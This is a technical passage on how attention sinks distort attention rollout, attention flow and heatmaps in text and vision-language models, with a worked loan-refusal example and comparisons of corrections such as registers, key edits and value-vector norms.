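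The rows of the rollout matrix then look almost the same, so the auditor gets nearly the same attribution for every output position. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes the general case, in which the rows approach a common profile when the layers mix strongly enough.

A strong sink speeds up this collapse, but the causal mask is enough to cause it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved this for the product of the attention matrices without a residual path. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, some of the remaining share moves to earlier tokens in each layer. If every permitted weight is at least $\epsilon$, then after *t* further layers the share on token *j* is at most

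$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\epsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

where *C* is a constant below one. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If all positions can attend to a prefix of *K* tokens, the scores collapse onto those *K* tokens together.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the case in which each position divides its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. Without a residual path, the influence of a token at relative position *x* in a long text (0 for the start, 1 for the end) after *H* layers has the density

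$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the formula gives a flat profile. With twelve layers, it puts 99.7% of the influence on the first 1% of the text, although no head has a sink, because early tokens lie on many more paths. The paper presents this as the true origin of attention sinks, but the flat profile for one layer is evidence against that. Path counting can't explain why a single head gives 80% of its attention to one token.

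BERT has no causal mask, so no token is fully absorbing, but its separators come close because they give over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. If all other tokens gave the separators half of their attention in every layer, and the separators gave a tenth of theirs back, the separators' share of the rollout scores would settle at about 83%. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for three BERT-type models and three causal models, including Llama 3.2 3B. The scores are concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and maps of different sentences are hard to tell apart. The published maps cover only two texts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

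### The loan example over two layers

Suppose the loan model has two identical layers with the attention weights given earlier. In the mixed matrix, position B gives 0.4 to the beginning-of-sequence token D, 0.075 to "renting" and 0.525 to its own word, "defaulted". The row for "renting" has 0.4 on D and 0.6 on itself. Rollout from position B gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{D:}\quad & 0.4 \times 1 + 0.075 \times 0.4 + 0.525 \times 0.4 = 0.64\\
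\text{"renting":}\quad & 0.075 \times 0.6 + 0.525 \times 0.075 = 0.084\\
\text{"defaulted":}\quad & 0.525 \times 0.525 = 0.276
\end{aligned}$$

For flow, the narrower pipe on each path sets what the path can carry:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{D:}\quad & 0.4 + 0.075 + 0.4 = 0.875\\
\text{"renting":}\quad & 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15\\
\text{"defaulted":}\quad & 0.525
\end{aligned}$$

The flow scores add up to 1.55 because the algorithm computes each token's flow as if the others used no capacity.

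Both methods rank D first. They now rank "defaulted" above "renting", which matches the words' real contributions to the refusal, but only by coincidence, because neither method uses the value vectors. "Defaulted" gains because the auditor reads the decision at its position and the residual half of each row stays there, so any other word in that position would have gained just as much.

Adding layers affects the two methods differently. With 12 identical layers, rollout leaves 0.2% for the two words together. Flow to D reaches its maximum of 1, the most that can leave position B, with only three layers, but neither word's score shrinks. "Defaulted" stays at 0.525 at any depth, while "renting" gains 0.075 with each layer and overtakes it at the eighth. Flow therefore avoids rollout's near-zero word scores, but its ranking of the words can depend on the number of layers, even when the layers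 are identical.

### Removing the sink

The obvious fix is to remove D from the scores. The result depends on whether the auditor removes it before or after multiplying the layers' attention matrices.

| Rollout for the loan example, two layers | "renting" | "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop D at the end and rescale | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Drop D in each layer and rescale, then mix and multiply | 0.61 | 0.39 |

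The ranking reverses because the two procedures give the residual connection different shares. In the original mixed matrix, a row consists of 1/2 for the residual connection, *s*/2 for D and $(1-s)/2$ for attention to the other tokens. Taking D out of this mixture and rescaling raises the residual share from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1/2}{1-s/2} = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

which is 0.83 when *s* is 0.8. If every position gives D the same share, dropping D at the end is equivalent to using this larger residual share in every layer. Dropping D before mixing leaves the residual share at 1/2, and the remaining words divide the whole attention half between them.

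Dropping a no-op token at the end is easier to defend than dropping it in each layer. Suppose D's value vector is zero and the other value vectors are as long as the vectors that the residual connection carries. The attention weights on the other tokens then add up to $1-s$, compared with 1 for the residual connection, so the residual share of the total is $1/(2-s)$. Dropping D in each layer would instead multiply the head's contribution by five. Neither procedure is safe for a sink that stores content, as some full stops do.

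Neither repair stops the absorption. Once D is gone, "renting" is the first remaining token and can attend only to itself, so it becomes the new absorbing token. With 12 identical layers, "renting" gets 80% of the score if D is dropped at the end and 99.6% if D is dropped in each layer. An auditor would then see a plausible word at the top of a map with no sink in it, although much of that word's score comes from its position.

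*Order-Level Attention Similarity* uses an automatic version of late removal, which zeroes every rollout score more than three standard deviations above its row's mean. This catches sinks anywhere in the text, but it can also erase a word that the model relied on. In a text of ten tokens or fewer, no score can exceed the threshold.

### Measuring the residual share

If sinks change how much the attention heads add, an auditor could measure the residual share instead of fixing it at one half. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed split with a measured attention share $\lambda_l$ for each layer:

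$$M_l = (1-\lambda_l)\,I + \lambda_l A_l, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{\lVert x^{\text{out}}\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x^{\text{in}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert x^{\text{out}}\rVert}$$

Here $x^{\text{in}}$ stands for the vectors entering the attention block, *a* for what attention adds to them, and $x^{\text{out}}$ for the sum. When heads direct their attention to a no-op token, *a* is short and $\lambda_l$ is small, so the measured share moves in the same direction as dropping D at the end.

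They tested three versions of rollout on ten causal models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using texts of 256 tokens. For each position in the text, they compared the average rollout score with the average gradient of the predicted token's probability. They measured the gap as how far the scores would have to move to match the gradients, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean gap was 0.62 when rollout ignored the residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with the measured share. Influence, as measured by the gradient, was usually highest at the beginning and end of the text, while the fixed-half scores were concentrated near the first token.

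Gradients have their own weaknesses, so the researchers repeated the test by blanking out tokens. The gap was 0.63 with the fixed half and 0.10 with the measured share. On longer texts of 2,048 tokens, the fixed half did almost as well as the measured share in a 30-layer BLOOM model (0.15 compared with 0.14), but far worse in a 64-layer Qwen2.5 model (0.74 compared with 0.06).

Their theorem helps explain why depth matters. Under conditions that keep the attention weights above a fixed minimum, rollout collapses onto the first token as layers are added if the attention shares $\lambda_l$ sum to infinity. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep part of the score. A fixed share of one half at every layer sums to infinity, so fixed-half rollout eventually collapses.

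These results don't validate rollout for individual decisions. The profiles are averages over about 1,000 texts, so they show which positions tend to matter, not which word mattered in one application. The researchers also modified the attention matrices. Five of the models use ALiBi, which lowers attention scores with distance. For these, the researchers removed all dependence on content, so the matrices contained no learned sink. For the other five, they weighted attention by the value vectors. With raw attention weights, a strong sink would still dominate. For example, if $\lambda$ were 0.1 in every layer and *s* were 0.6, the first token would have 86% of the score after 32 layers.

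Even an accurate split between attention and the residual connection would only improve the description of how information moves between positions. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that all attention-based methods, including rollout, trace the model's internal routing but do not measure a token's influence on the prediction.

### Attention flow in text generators

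Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, extended attention flow to causal models and encoder-decoder translation models. In their causal version, each position connects only to itself and earlier positions, and the algorithm measures flow to the position that predicts the next token. Computing the scores for a short sentence in GPT-2 took one to two seconds on a personal computer. Metzger and colleagues suggest merging layers or grouping tokens for larger models.

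They also tried to correct for position. If every pipe had the same capacity *c*, they reasoned, every token should score *c*. In a causal network with at least two layers, a token's maximum flow would instead be *c* times the number of positions from that token to the output position, so the correction should divide by this number. In the loan example, D's score would be divided by three and that of "renting" by two, which gives 0.29 for D, 0.075 for "renting" and 0.525 for "defaulted". But the divisor printed in the paper, for token *m* and predicted position *n* among *O* tokens, is

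$$1 + (O-(n-m)) - m = 1 + O - n$$

This is the same for every token, so it can't change their ranking.

In long texts, the corrected formula would have a different problem: it would give distant tokens very low scores, whether they were sinks or decisive words. At most 1 unit of flow can leave the output position, so a token 500 positions back would score at most about 0.002.

Metzger and colleagues found a heavy bias toward the first token, whatever the input, in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. They suggested that extra attention to the first token might be useful for DialogPT because Reddit replies are often very short. An attention sink is a simpler explanation, since GPT-2 has the same bias.

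Another of their examples shows that flow can miss a decisive token even in a model without a causal mask. RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji lowered that probability to 0.10 and changed the label to positive, but flow still ranked "killer" as the most important ordinary token. When the researchers computed flow for one head at a time, they found that averaging over heads had hidden some heads whose entire flow went to the emoji.

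### Shapley values and Generalized Attention Flow

Some researchers defend flow scores by arguing that they are Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to the group's payoff by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley values are the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that players who contribute equally receive equal shares.

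Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued in 2021 that attention flow produces Shapley values, with tokens as players and total flow as the payoff. Metzger and colleagues objected that the same pipe further along can limit the flow from several tokens, so what one token adds depends on which others are already in the group. They computed a separate maximum flow for each token and defined a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but only trivially, as they acknowledge. In the loan example, D's Shapley value in this game is 0.875, the highest of the three, although D contributes nothing to the refusal.

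The fairness conditions apply only to the chosen payoff. Sarpong and Commey write that choosing the payoff is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. In their survey, the payoff of a group of features represents the model's prediction when only those features are present. A Shapley value of flow divides up attention capacity and does not directly measure the probability of refusal.

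In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also objected to the 2021 argument because the maximum flow to all tokens at once is often not unique. In the loan example, a total flow of 1 can leave position B and reach the inputs in many ways. "Defaulted" can receive anything from 0.05 to 0.525 of it, and D anything from 0.4 to 0.875, without changing the total. The scores an auditor sees may therefore depend on how the software searches for a solution.

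To make the best flow unique, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in a pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity. They prove the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the payoff is again a sum of flows that the algorithm has already computed, so the proof has the same limited meaning.

Their change to the capacities matters more for sinks. In the version that performed best, each capacity is the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, with negative products set to zero, averaged over heads. Because that gradient depends on the value vector, the products at position B in the loan example are 0 for D, 0.15 for "renting" and 0.20 for "defaulted". The connection to the sink therefore has no capacity, and "defaulted" correctly ranks above "renting". However, setting negative products to zero also removes evidence in the applicant's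 favour from the map.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared versions of attention flow by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring the average fall in the predicted label's probability. On a large set of film reviews, the fall was 0.313 with plain attention weights as capacities and 0.498 with the weights multiplied by their gradients. Gradients alone gave 0.491, so nearly all the improvement on that dataset came from the gradients. On Yelp reviews, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.398 to 0.429. All the models were encoders without a causal mask, so the tests don't show how well the method handles a first-token sink. The optimization also slows as texts get longer.

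### When attention weights do not sum to one

Rollout relies on every row of the attention matrix summing to one. The rows don't sum to one in models with a learned sink term, such as gpt-oss and, as Su and colleagues report, MiMo-V2-Flash. The sink term doesn't appear in the matrix, so an auditor has no sink to remove but still has to decide how to rescale the rows.

Suppose the loan model had a learned sink term in place of D. The row for position B would hold 0.15 and 0.05. An auditor who follows the original method adds the identity matrix first and then rescales, so a row with attention sum *r* gets a residual share of $1/(1+r)$. Here *r* is 0.2 and the share is 0.83. The resulting scores are 0.23 for "renting" and 0.77 for "defaulted", the same as when D is dropped at the end. Software that rescales the attention weights to sum to one before adding the identity matrix gives 0.61 and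 0.39, so the order of these two steps would determine which word ranks first.

With sigmoid attention, a row can sum to more or less than one. *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports that, on 1,953 sequences of 512 tokens, these sums varied between positions in the same layer. Rescaling each row to sum to one erases information about how much the head adds at that position. Without rescaling, a row that sums to 4 sums to 2.5 after rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, and the product of matrices with such rows grows with every layer.

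Replacing the softmax with a ReLU function, which turns negative scores into zeros, allows a head to attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) compares the two on a synthetic task with a trigger token. At positions without the trigger, the softmax model put nearly all of its attention on the first token. The ReLU model performed about as well while putting almost no attention there. An auditor can handle a row of zeros by adding the identity matrix before rescaling, which makes the residual share 1. Rescaling the attention row first would divide by zero.

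Attention flow works with any non-negative capacities, so its algorithm needs no change for these models. But the amount of flow that can leave the output position varies from text to text, so scores for two loan applications are no longer on the same scale.

Gated attention is easier to overlook because its rows do sum to one. Its weaker sink reduces the pull toward the first token, but a head whose gate is almost closed still counts fully in the attention half of the rollout matrix. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure the length of the vector that attention adds, which would capture the gate's effect.

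## Attention heatmaps over images

Image models have attention sinks, as text models do, often on patches of plain background. A model that correctly answers a question about a distant bicycle may give most of its in-image attention to a piece of empty sky. Heatmaps over images seem easier to check than heatmaps over text because anyone can see whether the bright part covers the right object, but sinks can make that check unreliable.

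### Reading a heatmap off a model

A vision transformer divides an image into small square patches and turns each into a token. Many of these models add a classification token, whose final vector represents the whole image. To make a heatmap, researchers usually take the last layer's attention from the classification token to each patch, average it over the heads and place each average at its patch's position in the image. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) distinguish this attention map from a feature map, which shows the length of each patch's final vector.

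A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. A vision transformer encodes the image, a connector converts the results into image tokens, and a language model processes these tokens together with the question. The heatmap shows the language model's attention from the text to the image tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, average this attention over the *H* heads of a layer and over the question tokens *Q*, then rescale it so that the image tokens *I* sum to one:

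$$a_j = \frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{i\in Q}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}, \qquad r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{j'\in I} a_{j'}}$$

The rescaled share $r_j$ does not show how little attention the image receives in total. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the tested models, a single text token receives more than half of the question's attention.

People came to trust these maps partly because some early ones looked very good. DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, often produced last-layer maps that followed the outlines of objects, and the LOST method used DINO's features to find objects without supervision. In vision-language models, the map for the word "bird" is often bright on the bird. Developers now use such maps to choose which region to enlarge, to locate objects, and to save computation by discarding the least-attended image tokens.

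A common way to score a heatmap is to split it into foreground and background and compare the result with outlines that people drew. This measures whether the map highlights the object, not whether the bright patches drove the output, so a high score is better evidence that the map is plausible than that it is faithful.

### High-norm patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found isolated bright patches in the attention maps of DINOv2 and of models trained with labels or captions, but not in those of the original DINO. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the tokens had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens mostly occurred on patches that resembled their neighbours, such as uniform background.

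Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. A classifier could recover the patch's position from a high-norm token 23% of the time, compared with 42% for an ordinary token. But it could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from a high-norm token 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary one. They concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. On a scanned loan application, a blank margin that is bright in the heatmap could therefore hold a summary of the page.

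"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposed adding registers, which are extra learned tokens that do not come from the image and are discarded at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother. On one dataset, LOST's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35% to 55%. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on captions, the rate fell slightly, from 39% to 37%.

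When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated this work on more models, they found high-norm tokens in some small models as well as large ones. They also found patches that were bright in attention maps but whose final vectors had ordinary norms, for instance in the second-largest DINOv2 model. An auditor who screens for high-norm tokens would miss those patches.

Registers originally required training a new model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, showed how to add one to a model that is already trained. In OpenCLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons in one layer that were consistently very active on the high-norm patches. They appended an empty token, copied each such neuron's highest activation to it and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the new token, and accuracy hardly changed. Setting the neurons to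 zero without adding the token lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs these activations somewhere, though not on any particular patch.

Adding a register also worked on the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model. High-norm patches from the encoder had attracted attention in the language model too, creating bright spots in its attention maps. The register removed these spots, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. One cleaned map was bright on the wrong person for a question about the "man closest to us", which is the kind of error an auditor would want to see.

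A smoother map does not always fit the object better. Adding the register raised the overlap between OpenCLIP's heatmaps and human-drawn outlines from 34.7 to 40.0 out of 100, but raised DINOv2's only from 38.3 to 38.9. A DINOv2 model trained with registers scored lower, at 33.9.

Registers do not eliminate sinks either. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in DINOv2 absorb most of the attention that sinks on patches and the classification token would otherwise receive. Most of these register sinks look like no-ops, and a smaller group look like broadcasts. A heatmap that shows only patches omits this attention, so an auditor should report how much went to the registers.

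Fesser and colleagues also replaced a broadcast sink's value vector with one from a different image. This changed the final representations much less than inserting an ordinary value vector did, so in the heads they tested, the sink's contribution was largely the same for every image. This complicates the idea that these sinks pass on a summary of the image. A classifier may find information about the image in a token even if the heads that attend to the token pass on little of that information.

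The location of the sinks depends on the model. A blog post, *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, reports sinks at four fixed corner patches in DINOv2, at four fixed patches in SigLIP, and at patches that vary with the image in the middle layers of CLIP. It reports almost no sinks in a diffusion transformer. In DINOv2, swapping the directions of key vectors between sinks and other tokens moved 99% of the attention with them, whereas swapping only the lengths changed it by less than 2%.

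SigLIP's sinks have caused problems in practice. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics report, traces unreadable attention maps to a few extremely long SigLIP position vectors, one with a length of 313 when the average was 22. After the policy's developers added registers and learned sinks, the attention in one published map followed the popcorn bag that the robot was reaching for. The policy had also been trained further by then, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the added tokens.

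### Visual sinks in ten vision-language models

Zhang and colleagues studied ten vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. They used V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, with a box marking the relevant object. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside this box that receives at least 100 times its uniform share of the in-image attention. This threshold is $n\,r_j \ge 100$, where $n$ is the number of image tokens and $r_j$ is token $j$'s share of the in-image attention. An image in V\* becomes about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so a sink there has at least 3% of the in-image attention. In Gemma-4, which uses about 1,080 tokens, a sink has over 9%, so sink counts are not strictly comparable between models.

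A token outside the box could still be relevant to the question. To check, the researchers replaced each question with a generic prompt and found that the set of sinks in the late layers barely changed.

In seven of the ten models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the in-image attention at the layer where they were strongest. Each image usually had only one to five sinks. In the other three models, sinks received at most 12%.

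The language model seems to strongly influence whether visual sinks form. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% of in-image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows that the encoder can matter too, at least in an older model.

### Finding sinks by their keys

Zhang and colleagues suspected that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the language model's own sink, which they call the text sink. They measured this with a centred cosine similarity, where $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_t$ the text sink's key and $\bar k$ the average key of the image tokens:

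$$\tilde c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_t-\bar k)}{\lVert k_j-\bar k\rVert\;\lVert k_t-\bar k\rVert}$$

Subtracting the average removes whatever all the image keys have in common. The researchers compared this score with five other possible detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen other image token. The centred similarity had an AUC of at least 0.99 in all seven affected models. Earlier work had used the length of the token's vector in the residual stream, but the AUC of that measure fell to 0.25 in one Gemma-4 model, which is worse than guessing.

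An AUC of 0.99 can still leave false alarms because very few image tokens are sinks. With about 1,080 image tokens, around ten ordinary tokens score higher than a typical sink at that AUC. In Gemma-4, the highest-scoring tokens are often not the sinks. In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with sinks, however, the score identified nearly all the individual sinks.

The researchers ran tests on 20 images in four models to see whether the key's direction causes the attention. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention. Removing the text sink's direction from the visual sinks' keys reduced the visual sinks' share to zero in three models. It only halved the share in Pixtral, where ordinary image keys point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction still stands out. In *Beyond the Sink Token*,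 Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on keys in four other models. Copying the text sink's key to another token greatly increased attention to that token, while copying the sink's value vector hardly increased it.

### Removing sinks from the map

Zhang and colleagues use this direction to clean the map. In each layer, they flag image tokens with a centred similarity above 0.5 and edit their keys. With $\hat u$ for the text sink's key scaled to length one,

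$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \Bigl(k_j\cdot\hat u - \operatorname{median}_{j'\in I}(k_{j'}\cdot\hat u)\Bigr)\,\hat u$$

If a sink's key has a component of 9 along this direction and the median image key has a component of 1, the edit subtracts 8 from the sink's component. It doesn't change the rest of the key or any of the queries and value vectors in that layer. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer exceed the threshold, the method does not edit that layer.

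| Model | In-image attention on sinks, strongest layer | Top patch on the object, before and after | Text sink's share, before and after | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | not reported | 85% |
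| Gemma-4-E4B | 66% | 0% → 0% | not reported | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81% | 0% → 0% | not reported | 78% |

In the first four models, the most-attended patch falls on the object much more often after the edit, while the answers hardly change. The object gains no attention, because the attention that the visual sinks held returns to the text sink. The softmax helps explain this. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the text sink, 30% to a visual sink, 1% to the object and 9% to other patches. If the visual sink's weight drops to zero, the others grow in proportion, so the text sink gets about 86% and the object 1.4%. But the object's share of in-image attention rises from 2.5% to 10%, so a heatmap that shows only in-image attention would exaggerate the change.

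These sinks add little to the output. At the strongest layer, they held 29% to 77% of the in-image attention in the four models but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. Their value vectors were short and pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's.

The edit matters most to people or programs that use the map. Zhang and colleagues had the models enlarge the most-attended region when they became uncertain while reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged region missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across the comparisons that used both maps, enlarging a region improved accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. These results show that the cleaned map is better for locating useful evidence, but not that the model had relied on that region for its original answer.

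Blanking out the brightest patches is simpler than the key edit but works less well. When the researchers removed every token above 100 times the uniform share, the top patch in Qwen3-VL-8B fell on the object 20% of the time, compared with 45% for the key edit over the same layers. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, 85% of the tokens above that threshold were on the object, so blanking them out would remove the evidence that the model attended to it.

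The choice of layer also matters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top patch of the raw map was on the object for 80% of images at the best layer, and for none at the layer with the strongest sinks. *SAGE* (2026) shows a similar pattern in another vision-language model, where early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, and middle layers attend to regions that depend on it. An auditor can look for prompt-sensitive layers by comparing each layer's map for the real question with its map for an unrelated one. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two maps differed most at layers 18 to 21 of 36. The auditor does not need to decide in advance which part of the image the model should attend to.

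The edit can also make the model worse. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which has only weak sinks, it lowered accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61% and created a new concentration of attention in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy back to 65%, about the same as a second run of the unedited model. An auditor should therefore check that the edit hasn't changed the model's output before using a cleaned map.

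### Sinks that affect the output

Gemma-4 is the clear exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. When a long run of image tokens separates the question from the text sink, the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink in these layers, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window. Between 37% and 49% of the question's attention then went to the text before the image, and attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds. Shrinking the image also made it coarser, so the test did not isolate the effect of the window.

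Unlike the sinks in the other four models, Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. They supply most of the attention output in the layers where they are strongest, and removing their contribution greatly changes the output's direction. The key edit hardly cleared Gemma-4's map, yet it changed 22% of the answers in the smallest model. Deleting these bright patches from a heatmap would hide something that affects the output.

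The size of this effect is uncertain. For Gemma-4-12B, the edit shifted the output probabilities far more on V\* than on two other sets of high-resolution images, and Zhang and colleagues did not find out why. It is also unclear whether the sinks pass on information about the image or add much the same vector every time, as Fesser and colleagues found for broadcast sinks in vision transformers. A bright patch in a Gemma-4 heatmap therefore shouldn't be dismissed, but it isn't evidence that the model used the part of the picture under it.

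Gemma-4 also has a few full-attention layers. These can attend to the text sink, and no image token in them takes a large share of the attention. Heatmaps from these layers match the object better, but they leave out the sliding-window layers, which make up most of the model's layers and include those where the sinks dominate the attention output.

Image sinks can be informative in other models as well. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two kinds of sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B: high-norm tokens from the vision encoder and sinks that form in the language model. The encoder's sinks received about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens. When they translated these sinks into words, those from pictures of cats gave words associated with cats. A model that received only the encoder's sinks did well on questions about the whole scene in simple images,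 while removing these sinks helped with questions about local details.

The near-perfect agreement in Qwen3-VL-8B may therefore not extend to every kind of question. Zhang and colleagues compared answers to questions about small details, and Luo and colleagues would expect losing a global summary to matter least for those. An auditor would need to repeat the check for questions about the whole image, such as whether a photograph looks threatening.

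### Moving sink attention to other patches

Earlier work treated attention on visual sinks as waste that could be put to better use. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, identified these sinks by extreme values in a few coordinates of their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking attention to them had little effect on performance, while blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. Kang and colleagues then selected heads that focus on the image and, within those heads, moved 60% of the attention on sinks to the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

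All six models the researchers tested scored higher, usually by a small amount. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, and from 84.8% to 85.9% on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image. The method only worked on selected heads. When the researchers redistributed attention in every head, the model could no longer produce answers.

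Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. It at least doubled attention to the object in both models but did not improve accuracy, and it disturbed the output more than their key edit did. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the two groups used different methods, models and benchmarks. Kang and colleagues took attention from text sinks as well as image sinks, and text sinks hold much more of it. They also kept redistributing attention while the model wrote its answer. Zhang and colleagues moved only the attention on image sinks, and only while the model processed the prompt.

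Redistributing attention toward the image is less useful for an audit, even if it improves answers, because the new heatmap comes from an altered model. If that model answers correctly where the original did not, its heatmap cannot explain the original's mistake.

Zhu and colleagues found that the sink's direction also affects the competition between ordinary patches. An edit to the sink's key alone leaves the ratio between any two other tokens' weights in that layer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead removed a fraction $\beta$ of the component along $\hat u$ from every key. For a query *q* and the softmax's scaling factor *c*, the ratio between tokens *j* and *i* then changes by

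$$\Delta\log\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_i} = -\beta\,c\,(q\cdot\hat u)\,\bigl((k_j-k_i)\cdot\hat u\bigr)$$

Most of the measured queries at the end of the prompt pointed partly along the sink's direction. For such a query, the edit favours patches whose keys point less towards the sink. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and less than one point in two other models. So even without the sinks, one patch may outrank another partly because its key points more towards the text sink.

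## Corrections that use value vectors

Dropping a sink from a heatmap, or editing its key, changes the weights that an auditor sees but still leaves out half of what the head computes. With *W* for the matrix that maps a head's output back to the model's full width, what position *i* receives from token *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \tilde v_j = v_j W$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the transformed value vector. In the loan example, these products are 0 for the beginning-of-sequence token D, 0.15 for "renting" and 0.20 for "defaulted". "Defaulted" leads with 57% of the total and "renting" has the other 43%. The value vectors therefore correct the order of the words as well as the sink's score, whereas dropping D and rescaling the weights leaves "renting" first.

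### Norm-based analysis

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced this correction, which they call norm-based analysis, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They score each token by the length of its product, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rVert$. They applied the method to BERT on the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. By this measure, separators, classification tokens and punctuation generally contributed little.

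BERT tends to give special tokens and punctuation high weights where their transformed value vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so weight and length were nearly unrelated. Kobayashi and colleagues took the result for separators as support for the no-op hypothesis.

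The lengths of value vectors matter for ordinary words too. Within a typical head, their standard deviation was 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 for attention weights. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words mainly through their value vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights can't show.

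The researchers also trained a model to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. Scoring by vector length reproduced human word alignments more accurately than scoring by attention weight. This result is encouraging, but agreement with human alignments tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

Because a length has no sign, norm-based analysis cannot show whether a word counted for or against the applicant, which is a serious gap for an auditor. Suppose the application contained "employed" instead of "renting", with a value of −1 along the refusal direction. The products would be −0.15 and 0.20, and the output would fall from 0.35 to 0.05. Norm-based analysis would still give the two words 43% and 57%, although "employed" counted in the applicant's favour.

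### Effective attention

An alternative is to remove the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that different weights can produce the same output. A head's output is *AT*, where *A* is its attention matrix and the rows of *T* are the transformed value vectors. If a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, some rows of *T* are linear combinations of others. Infinitely many attention matrices then give the same output, even if the weights in each row must be positive and sum to one.

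Any attention matrix splits into two parts,

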